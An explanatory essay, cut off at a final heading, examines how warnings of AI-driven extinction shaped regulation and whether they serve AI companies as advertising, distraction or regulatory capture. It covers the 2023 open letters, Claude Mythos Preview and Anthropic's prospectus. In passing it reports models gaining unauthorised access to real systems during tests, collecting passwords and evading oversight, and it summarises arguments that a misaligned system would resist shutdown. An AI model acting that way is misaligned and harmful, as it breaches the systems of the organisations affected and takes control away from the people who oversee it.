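# How framing AI risk around human extinction affects regulation and safety research

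## What is the extinction framing of AI risk, and how did it reach governments?

People who use the extinction framing of AI risk present the danger of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as the possibility that it will end humanity or permanently disempower it. For years the idea circulated among a small number of philosophers, computer scientists and donors. It entered mainstream politics in 2023, when the heads of several leading AI companies signed a public warning that listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many researchers objected and instead favour the present-harms framing, in which the danger is mainly the damage AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and labour abuse.

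An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, while a catastrophic risk is a risk of very large damage that need not be permanent. Several laws define catastrophic risk by a number of deaths or the monetary value of the damage.

### Frames

In the study of politics, a frame is a choice of which facts about a problem to emphasize. That choice usually implies what the problem is, who causes it and who should fix it. The facts can all be true. For example, one newspaper can report a flood as a failure of the dykes and another as the result of building on a floodplain, and their readers will complain to different authorities. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) uses a related concept from the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, the "sociotechnical imaginary", which is a shared vision of the future that institutions adopt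 and then build into their agendas, funding and rules.

Under the extinction framing, GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, matters mostly as evidence that machines are catching up with people at general tasks and that a later system may escape anyone's control. This framing attributes the danger to a race between laboratories, and its remedy is for governments or the laboratories themselves to slow the race until researchers know how to control the systems it produces. The present-harms framing treats GPT-4 as a product that a company built from other people's writing and the work of low-paid contractors, and focuses on the people it misinforms or stereotypes now. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted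 regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

In the extinction framing, a future machine can be responsible for harm, whereas Gebru and colleagues hold only people and companies responsible. An inspector who accepted the extinction framing would test new models for dangerous abilities, while one who agreed with Gebru and colleagues would ask for the training data and labour contracts.

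### From Bostrom and Yudkowsky to the open letters

Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener warned in the mid-twentieth century that people might lose control of thinking machines. The modern argument owes most to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. Its proponents argue that a machine able to improve its own design might come to outthink people by a wide margin, and that nobody knows how to specify human values exactly enough to give them to such a machine as a goal. A very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, and humanity might not get a chance to correct the mistake. This argument led to a research programme and an effort to reach officials.

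That effort was already visible in 2016, when the White House asked the public for comments on AI. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) collects some of the replies. Without proposing regulation, Bostrom asked for research on ways to oversee a system when feedback is scarce, interrupt it, stop it from gaming its rewards, and infer what its users value. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, urged officials to "refrain from framing discussions of AI in alarming terms" while the risk remained speculative. The dispute over framing therefore predates ChatGPT by several years. That autumn, *Wired* asked President Obama about Bostrom's book. He thought it prudent to watch for signs of general intelligence, but had told the national security team to worry more about nearer-term dangers.

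Donations helped spread the idea. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade pressing elite institutions, through nonprofits and grants, to take existential risk from AI seriously. The people who came through those programmes found jobs in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

The argument reached the general public in March 2023 through *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose president is the physicist Max Tegmark. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk, the neural network pioneer John Hopfield, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the chief executive of Getty Images. The letter, quoted in GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control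 artificial intelligence race* (2023), called on all laboratories to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not.

Only two of the four questions in the *FLI open letter* concern machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" or a loss of control over civilisation, though people tend to remember the letter as a doomsday document. The other two are about propaganda and the automation of jobs. In a passage that appears in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, Gebru and colleagues agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed in 2021. They objected to its framing, in which "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the rest. One of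 them, Margaret Mitchell, also had a practical objection, reported in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4.

Ten weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the leading developers Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, though Meta's leaders did not. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, as well as professors of climate science and public health and a former president of Estonia.

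The sentence proposed no policy, such as a pause, a licence, a treaty or a new agency. Its sponsors wanted it to "open up discussion" because people found it hard to voice concern about the gravest risks, according to the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). In a forum post titled *Statement on AI Extinction*, the Center hoped to move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of ideas that respectable people can discuss in politics. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, called for guardrails, new institutions and cooperation on the scale of nuclear diplomacy, and mentioned misuse and misinformation as immediate risks. Signing the sentence did not commit anyone to those proposals. Its brevity probably explains the breadth of the coalition, since an executive about to train the next model and a professor who wanted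 to forbid it could both agree. It also left governments free to adopt the warning and attach whatever policy they liked.

### What officials wrote before and after

In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's words in a speech. Kayser-Bril (2026) cites this example in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decision-making. Kayser-Bril argues that the 2023 warnings changed what policymakers meant by "AI risk". According to the article, the phrase had previously referred to proven problems, and official documents, such as those from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021, never listed societal collapse among AI's risks.

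The observation holds for Europe. The European Commission's *Fostering a European approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which accompanied the first draft of the EU's AI Act, describes present harms. People may be unable to find out why an algorithm turned them down for a job, a promotion or a public benefit. Face recognition in public places intrudes on privacy, and badly designed systems make errors that undermine equal treatment. The explanatory text of the draft law itself, the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

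It is less clear which American document Kayser-Bril had in mind. The likeliest is the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), though it could be the companion research plan that the White House issued alongside it. The Council wrote that if machines outgrew human control, people might end up "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". But it concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy" because the right measures for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It argued that the best way to prepare for speculative dangers was to address existing problems of security, privacy and safety while funding some research on the longer term.

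Kayser-Bril's wording is defensible, because the passage appears in a survey of the technology and the Council's chapter on fairness and safety deals with more ordinary failures. But the passage shows that American officials already knew of the extinction argument in 2016, and knew that "influential industry leaders" were making it. Officials gave the argument more weight after 2023.

It is harder to say why the weight changed. Kayser-Bril credits the companies' campaign. But the Council had also advised that machines were very unlikely to match human intelligence in general within twenty years, and an official who stopped believing that forecast after seeing GPT-4 would have had a reason to reconsider even without lobbying. Oldenburg and Papyshev find traces of existential-risk thinking in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which used 10²⁶ computing operations in training as a trigger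 for regulation, and in the work of Britain's AI Security Institute on the most capable models. They concede that they cannot tell whether lobbying, the press or something else was responsible. The traces are also ambiguous, because a computing threshold suits a government worried about bioweapons as well as one worried about extinction, and the British institute also works on misuse and bias.

### Three groups and whom they would put in charge

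Oldenburg and Papyshev divide the wider debate into existential-risk proponents, accelerationists and critical AI scholars, and they read one manifesto from each.

The text chosen to represent the existential-risk proponents is MIRI's *The Problem* (2025). MIRI expects a superintelligent machine with the wrong goals to wipe out humanity, on purpose or as a side effect, and wants states to agree on a global "off switch" for AI development. Governments would hold authority jointly, advised by technical experts. The accelerationist text is the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who sees stagnation and regulators as the enemies and would leave decisions to entrepreneurs and markets.

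The critical scholars' manifesto comes from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded. Its researchers hold that technology will keep reproducing existing inequality unless the people it affects gain power over it. They want those communities to help design systems, to be paid for their part in the research, and to be able to refuse a system altogether, a right that neither of the other manifestos offers.

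The scheme represents each group with a single text, which hides many differences within the groups. MIRI accuses the laboratories of failing to treat the problem seriously, yet the heads of three laboratories signed the May statement. People who believe that AI might kill everyone can evidently want either to close the leading companies or to run one. The extinction framing narrows the choice of who should govern AI but does not settle it. The claim that only the leading developers can manage the danger is one position within the group, nearly the opposite of MIRI's. The scheme also obscures differences among the critical scholars. Oldenburg and Papyshev attribute to some of them the view that reform is futile, but also credit the school with favouring regulation and informing the EU's AI Act.

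*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the popular picture of "Ethics" against "Alignment" (roughly, present harms against extinction) as a caricature. It finds that the two sides do disagree about how likely AI is to escape control, and about the moral question of whether to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, or to attend first to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. But both sides distrust technology companies and support many of the same rules. AlgorithmWatch has taken up concerns from both sides. It published Kayser-Bril's attack on the industry's talk of extinction, and *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Müller and Spielkamp, sets out its position that long-term risks deserve serious attention along with current ones.

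### Truth, motive and effect

Much of the dispute confuses three questions that need different evidence: whether the risk is real, why people talk about it, and what effects that talk has. Bristow and colleagues report that some researchers focused on present harms separate these questions by asking the other side to acknowledge that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies "regardless of the validity of that concern". An executive might repeat a warning purely for publicity and turn out to be right. A scientist with no financial stake might give the same warning sincerely and still raise the value of AI companies, or frighten a parliament into writing a bad law.

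Kayser-Bril points out that none of the executives who signed the pause letter stopped developing AI, and infers that the moratorium may have had another objective. Their conduct is some evidence about their motives, but less than it seems. The letter asked for a pause that would "include all key actors", and someone who sincerely fears a race may want everyone to stop but refuse to stop alone. Their conduct is not evidence about whether AI could cause extinction, which is a separate question that is easily confused with motive.

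Effects are the easiest of the three to study, because they leave public traces in opinion surveys, legislative drafts, lobbying records and published research. It is harder to know what would have happened without the warnings. The Commission's 2021 proposal helps because it is a full draft of a major AI law from before the open letters, which researchers can compare with the final text. But ChatGPT was also released between the two versions, so a change could be a response to the warnings or to the technology.

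## How could warnings of extinction help the companies that issue them?

Companies that face regulation usually play down the dangers of their products, but AI executives who warn of extinction do the reverse. Kayser-Bril considers such warnings a new and very successful way of escaping regulation. By contrast, when the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, they decided to answer the research on smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril traces this older tactic through later industries to a court case in March 2026, in which experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. The nuclear industry could hardly deny that accidents happen, but it still minimised either their probability or their size.

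The same history fits a more charitable reading. If companies have learned over seventy years to reassure people, an executive who announces that the company's product might kill everyone may simply believe it. Anyone who prefers Kayser-Bril's reading has to explain how the warning would benefit the company. Critics have offered four mechanisms: advertising, indispensability, distraction and regulatory capture. People often mention them together, although they imply different predictions.

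### Four mechanisms

The advertising argument is that warnings of extinction persuade investors and customers that an AI company's products are extraordinarily powerful. Investors pay now for abilities that the company's models will have later, and they cannot inspect those abilities. They have little reason to trust the company's praise, because every company praises its products. A warning sounds like an admission, so people believe it more readily. Investors then pay more for the shares, and customers sign up. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, jokes, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Serazio adds that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, because otherwise nobody could explain where all the capital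 is going.

The argument suits AI better than it would suit tobacco, because causing cancer does not make a cigarette better, whereas the skill that lets a model break into a bank's network is nearly the same skill that lets it find and repair the bank's faulty code. The argument would be weaker if warnings made investors and customers warier, or if companies left the danger out of their sales material. Serazio's own study of more than seventy television commercials for AI offers some evidence of such omission. It found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, with people using AI to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. Serazio regards the commercials and the warnings as parts of one sales pitch. That is possible, but an argument that counts both cheerful and frightening messages as advertising is hard to disprove even if it is wrong.

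The indispensability argument is that warnings of extinction make governments depend on the companies. The danger is technical, and studying it requires access to the newest models, which only a few companies have. A government that accepts the danger therefore has to ask those companies for information, staff and advice on what the rules should be. Once it relies on them, it hesitates to fine them, break them up or close them. Kayser-Bril accuses the executives of seeking this dependence by arguing that only the makers of the systems can harness them. Bristow and colleagues list ways that talk of existential risk benefits companies, including the message that regulators should be terrified and that "only we can help you".

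Frightened officials might instead build their own expertise or take control away from the companies, and either would count against the argument that warnings make the companies seem indispensable. Britain has built some expertise of its own through its AI Security Institute. On the possibility of losing control to the government, Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, named the problem in the headline: "The government can shut it down". An official who believes that a product could end civilisation has a strong reason to confiscate it, so companies that hope to seem indispensable are relying on officials to accept the danger without drawing that conclusion.

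According to the distraction hypothesis, warnings of extinction help companies by drawing attention away from present harms. Reporters, legislators and regulators have limited time, and extinction takes up a large share of it because it is dramatic. A biased hiring program seems minor by comparison. The company then discusses rules for machines that do not exist yet and avoids rules that would cost it money this year. Kayser-Bril thinks this happened in 2023, when the AI Act was under negotiation and threatened the companies' profits, and compares it to Elon Musk's promotion in 2013 of the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to undermine plans for a high-speed railway in California. Bristow and colleagues list copyright and surveillance among the questions that companies get to avoid. If attention to present harms held up while talk of extinction spread, that would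 count against the hypothesis, provided one could tell how much attention those harms would have received otherwise.

Regulatory capture, by contrast, happens only if the warnings lead to rules. Complying with the rules takes tests, security measures and lawyers, which cost roughly the same whatever the size of the company. At a hypothetical $5 million a year, compliance would be unaffordable for a start-up with revenue of $10 million but a minor expense for a company with revenue of $10 billion. Small rivals give up and the large companies keep the market. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) describes the accusation that AI companies seek this outcome as a favourite of people who want faster AI development. They include David Sacks, an investor in Donald Trump's circle who has long accused Anthropic of using safety fears for political advantage.

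The capture argument would be much weaker if the companies that issue warnings fought binding rules, or if the rules they accepted fell only on the largest developers. President Biden's 2023 order fit the second case because its computing threshold burdened the companies issuing the warnings and spared their smallest rivals, though a threshold can still hurt a medium-sized competitor about to cross it. How the companies responded when legislators proposed binding laws is a better test of the argument.

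Critics who accuse AI companies of both distraction and capture need to say which rules they mean, because distraction would help the companies by keeping rules weak, while capture would help them by making rules strong. One consistent version is that the companies want costly rules for hypothetical machines and none for the products they sell today. Otherwise, critics can treat support for a law as proof of capture and opposition as proof of distraction, and nothing the companies do could count in their favour.

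Bristow and colleagues add two benefits that the four mechanisms leave out. AI companies find it easier to recruit, because work on a technology that could decide humanity's future sounds important. Media companies gain readers from sensational stories. Their catalogue collects claims without measuring any of them, and they withheld some references to protect individuals, so readers cannot trace every claim to its source.

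### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected versions of the distraction argument from newspapers and blogs, including an editorial in *Nature* and remarks by Timnit Gebru, and rebuilt them as a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment; technology executives dominate policy discussions while advocating self-regulation; AI companies frame public discussion around future risks; and political leaders focus their bills on possible future developments.
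2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, reject most of the first premise and doubt the second. They ask whether each of the four effects exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

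They accept that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they attribute the growth to ChatGPT, which also explains why people began to worry. ChatGPT is a good explanation for the total, but warnings could still have helped particular companies raise a larger share of the money, which is what the advertising argument is about.

One argument against the idea that extinction warnings give executives more influence over policy is that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the 2023 extinction statement, so executives were not alone in the discussion. But a list of signatures is weak evidence of who gets a meeting with a minister. A stronger argument is that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy discussions in their fields while minimising the risks, which suggests that powerful companies do not need to talk about extinction to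 get policymakers' attention.

The reply on framing is the weakest. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies steer discussion towards the future. They mention that Google's chief executive called the biased pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" in 2024 and took the feature offline, but any company would apologise for an embarrassment on that scale. They also cite whistleblowers who complained that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks, and infer that OpenAI's strategy was to suppress discussion of all harms. But a company that wanted to distract people would also keep quiet about its current failings while talking freely about the distant future.

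The evidence about politicians is firmer. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills against deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk from the largest models. Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. So politicians at that time had not stopped addressing present harms to focus on future ones. The evidence ends in 2024, before much of the lawmaking on the subject.

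Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise. They argue that attention is not a fixed quantity, since someone who becomes alarmed about AI may take an interest in all of its dangers. They cite a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, which found that searches for AI ethics and funding for organisations in that field had held steady or grown. But they overlook their own point about ChatGPT. If ChatGPT rather than the warnings explains the rise in investment, it may also explain why interest in ethics held up, and that interest might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. They concede that some conflict is likely. For example, a regulator worried about bias would want developers to clean their training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

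Swoboda and colleagues also state the argument in a form that is easier to defeat than it should be. Their first premise is false if any one of the four effects is missing, but a critic needs to show only one way that warnings distract. Their conclusion that the claims are "largely unsupported" was fair given the evidence they had. It means that critics had not demonstrated distraction, which may still happen. Survey experiments can provide better evidence, at least about public opinion, by comparing people who have read a warning with people who have not.

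### Do the executives believe their warnings?

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) calls the stories about advertising, distraction and capture "clearly false". Much of its argument depends on who fears extinction from AI and when they began to fear it.

If AI companies had invented the fear of extinction, people outside them should share it less. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 10% or more, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. People who answer such surveys may worry more than people who ignore them, and the figures do not compare academics with company staff directly, but they do show that the belief is common among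 people with no financial stake in the companies. Alexander also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who began warning publicly in 2023, and describes both as unaffiliated with a major AI company. Hinton was unaffiliated only after he resigned from Google that year. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he is not worried.

Several people gave up or risked money when they left AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic made headlines in September 2026, probably gave up shares worth millions. Resignations like these are strong evidence that the people who left were sincere, but weaker evidence that the executives who stayed are.

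The best evidence of the executives' motives is what they said before they had anything to sell. Alexander points to a 62-page record of a discussion in October 2013, in which Dario Amodei debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in technology. By 2017 Amodei was an employee of OpenAI, and he said on a podcast that he worried about an arms race between developers. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would coordinate with an international body. Hedley later recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, could not see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking how to raise more money. This is one person's memory of a quarrel, but it suggests that Brockman, the executive most interested in fundraising, did not see the warnings as a way to raise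 money.

Most heads of the largest technology companies have played the risk down, which is hard to explain if warnings are good for business in general. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described fears of an AI takeover as "more hysterical" than valid in 2016. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of general intelligence. Jensen Huang, who ran the chipmaker Nvidia until November 2026, compared AI to a microwave oven. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Huang advised developers to run as fast as they could, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Musk is the main exception, though Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed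 the extinction statement.

This pattern rules out a conspiracy of the whole industry, but it is weaker evidence against a narrower charge aimed at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon have mature businesses to protect, while a company asking investors to fund a technology that is not yet profitable may need a more dramatic story. A large company can also profit from another company's dramatic story if it has invested in that company, as Amazon has in Anthropic.

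In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023, after OpenAI had become famous, he said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and his September 2024 essay about the coming age of intelligence did not mention extinction. If warnings attracted capital, one would expect him to have issued more of them as he raised more. The autumn of 2026 fits the advertising argument better, because the warnings grew louder just as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. But their models had also become much more capable by then, which could also explain the warnings.

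Even if all of Alexander's evidence is sound and the executives mean every word, Serazio's argument is that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not its author intends it to advertise. A doctor who sincerely recommends an operation still collects the fee. Sincerity may even help, since investors may favour founders who believe they are building the most consequential machine in history, because such people work hard and are convincing. The market would then reward the warning without anyone having to lie. Alexander's evidence therefore refutes the idea of a plot but leaves the four mechanisms open, because they are claims about the warnings' effects.

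### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public, citing what it described as a leap in the model's ability to hack. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Withholding a product because it is too powerful can also be very effective advertising, and sceptics asked whether the danger was real.

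Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review found that Mythos was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, which means turning them into working attacks, and was about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear whether Mythos was much better in practice than earlier models at finding those flaws. Anthropic had therefore described a real jump in ability, but anyone who took its announcement to mean that Mythos was far better at every stage of hacking had overestimated the model.

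This result refutes the claim that the warning was empty, but not the advertising argument, which works at least as well when the product is as powerful as its maker implies. That argument depends on whether Anthropic gained more from the restriction than it lost. Anthropic briefly gave up sales to everyone outside the programme. On 9 June it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

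The restricted programme, Glasswing, helped Anthropic by putting it in touch with customers that any software company would want. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a post on a personal blog, relays a 2 June announcement that Anthropic was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. The restriction evidently did not deter investors, who put $65 billion into the company in May, before the general release, at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Lim (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears*. It is impossible to tell how much of the price they paid was for the original announcement, the model itself or the company's growth.

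The case also concerns a catastrophic risk from misuse, not extinction. Organisations could check Anthropic's description of the hacking danger against their own software within weeks, but nobody can check a warning about the end of humanity that way. Mythos therefore supports the idea that demonstrating a model's danger can also demonstrate its quality, but it is not good evidence that talk of extinction does the same.

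### The prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), in which it stated that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 50,400 in the filing of the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 in Meta's, and considered Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, the risk factors fill 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which also develops AI. Most of Anthropic's 93 pages cover ordinary matters such as regulation, keeping key staff and paying for computers, so the page count is a poor measure of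 how much the company discussed extinction.

Securities law can explain the extinction warning in Anthropic's prospectus. American law requires a company that sells shares to describe the important risks to their value. If it omits a risk it knew about and the shares fall as a result, buyers can sue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, recalls that Amodei had put the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. If the prospectus had omitted the subject, shareholders' lawyers could have quoted him. In September, Semafor had already asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how lawyers would handle the issue. The company would have had to include some such warning whether it wanted to hide the danger or boast of it, so the warning is not evidence of either motive.

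The State of AI, a news site, contrasts Anthropic's prospectus with the company's earlier warnings. For five years, talk of existential risk had almost no downside for the company and distinguished it from competitors, but it can be held liable for what it says in a prospectus. If the advertising argument is right, Anthropic would have emphasized the danger there as much as its lawyers allowed, because a prospectus is for people deciding whether to invest.

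Anthropic's S-1 filing seems to play down the danger of extinction. In the key sentence, which DMNews quotes in full, Anthropic reports that people inside and outside the company have raised the concern that AI may end humanity if developers build and run it without appropriate safeguards. It does not state that its own models may do so. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the prolific AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) found existential risk "mentioned briefly only in the passive voice" and the problem of controlling AI treated as a routine technical matter. Mowshowitz's impression was that Anthropic played down the danger considerably, and that it wanted credit for a grand mission but otherwise wanted to sound like a normal company.

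Mills and Mowshowitz reach different verdicts because they make different comparisons. Anthropic's filing is extreme compared with other companies' filings but subdued compared with what its chief executive says in public. The second comparison matters more for the advertising argument, and it suggests that Anthropic's management expected frank talk of extinction to lower the share price, or at least not to raise it. That inference is not certain, because cautious lawyers could have produced the same wording. But Anthropic also expected fear to be bad for business. Before the prospectus was published, Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that it would present the public's hostility to AI as a key risk factor, which a company would have no reason to do if it believed fear sold its product.

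Other passages support the critics. In their letter to prospective shareholders, quoted by Ortutay, the founders write that to build AI "is to harness cognition itself", and that anything so powerful can do harm as well as good. They make the same connection between power and danger that Serazio describes. Ortutay also notes that Anthropic presented the IPO as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, which comes close to the indispensability claim.

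According to Lim, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the probability of a catastrophe would rise as AI systems took over AI research faster than people could evaluate and safeguard them. According to Mowshowitz, the same document makes this automation the core of the business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by DMNews, accused the company of warning the public about self-improving AI while boasting of it to investors as a "competitive advantage". So the ability that Anthropic considers most dangerous is also the one it asks shareholders to pay for. The argument that such warnings work as advertising depends on this link between danger and value. It also requires the warning to raise the price investors will pay beyond what the ability alone would justify, and the prospectus gives no evidence of that.

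Anthropic's more concrete admissions are unflattering. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests, and that one of the models had collected passwords and changed settings. It also warned that its models were getting better at evading oversight, and that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the damage from a serious accident. A record of break-ins mainly suggests a risk of lawsuits, so it is less likely to impress a buyer than the vague possibility that a future machine will be too clever for humanity.

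### How investors and customers reacted

Stock prices offer some evidence on whether the warnings help, though all of it has other explanations. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq index fell by 1% on 14 September 2026, after the heads of AI companies had called for slower development. If the warning had worked as advertising, prices should have risen. But the executives had also proposed a slowdown, which would reduce the sales of many companies in the index whatever investors thought about extinction. The Nasdaq and the S&P 500 both rose on the day Anthropic published its prospectus. Lim attributes the rise to the filing, which also contained figures on the company's growth.

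The analysts Lim interviewed welcomed the openness of the disclosures. In the short term, investors might demand a higher return for holding AI shares, because they would have to reconsider the risks of misuse and regulation. James Ooi, a strategist at Tiger Brokers, thought the disclosures would help in the long run because they showed that management was aware of the dangers. Other commentators hardly considered extinction. The Irish Times' *Never mind the ‘risk to humanity’, Anthropic’s IPO raises more prosaic concerns* (2026) focused more on the concern that too many new shares were coming to market at once.

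On 19 November Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, according to DMNews. The shares closed that day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) put the company's value at over $1.3 trillion, well above the figure for May but far below the $2 trillion that some had expected. It listed causes for the shortfall that were unrelated to the prospectus: a scandal at Nvidia, rising debt in the industry, and the election of politicians who oppose data centres. The shares fell by more than 6% before the market opened the next morning, which *Anthropic shares slide as AI selloff tests record IPO debut* (Randall, 2026) attributed to doubts about the economics of AI.

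Investors, then, did not treat the warning as a reason to stay away, but this is weaker evidence for the advertising argument than it seems. Amodei had been discussing extinction for years before the filing, so the price would already have reflected any effect of his statements. The risk of extinction should also barely affect the price of any one company's shares, because a shareholder who sells Anthropic to buy a supermarket chain or a government bond is no better protected if humanity ends. Investors can therefore rationally ignore the possibility even if they consider it likely, and a high price does not show that they find it absurd or attractive. They do have reason to care if a warning might lead to stricter laws, delayed products or a political campaign against the company. Two days after the filing, for example, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei that the risks demanded more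 scrutiny before the company went public.

Anthropic's reputation for caution may also make it less attractive to some investors, though it could still benefit the company overall. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that the company is legally a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' interests against the benefit of humanity, and that some investors might pay less for its shares as a result. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* called safety central to the brand but wanted to know whether stronger safeguards would slow down new products.

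There is much less evidence about how these warnings affect customers. Nolan reports that Anthropic expected its quarrel with the Pentagon to make some customers delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. But the quarrel began when Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so it does not show how customers respond to warnings of extinction. Businesses can also try a model on their own work before paying for it, so they have less need than investors to infer its quality from a warning.

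Bristow and colleagues list recruitment as one of the benefits, and there is at least one documented case. According to The State of AI, Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and resigned within the year, publicly accusing AI developers of "gambling with our lives". The reputation helped Anthropic recruit a researcher who took its warnings seriously, although he left because he thought the company did not take them seriously enough.

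## Do extinction warnings draw public concern away from present harms?

Part of the distraction hypothesis is that ordinary people who start to worry about extinction will worry less about discrimination, fraud or lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues replied that attention is not a fixed quantity, but neither they nor the critics they were answering ran an experiment to support their position. Psychologists had already spent years studying the same question in relation to climate change.

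### The finite pool of worry

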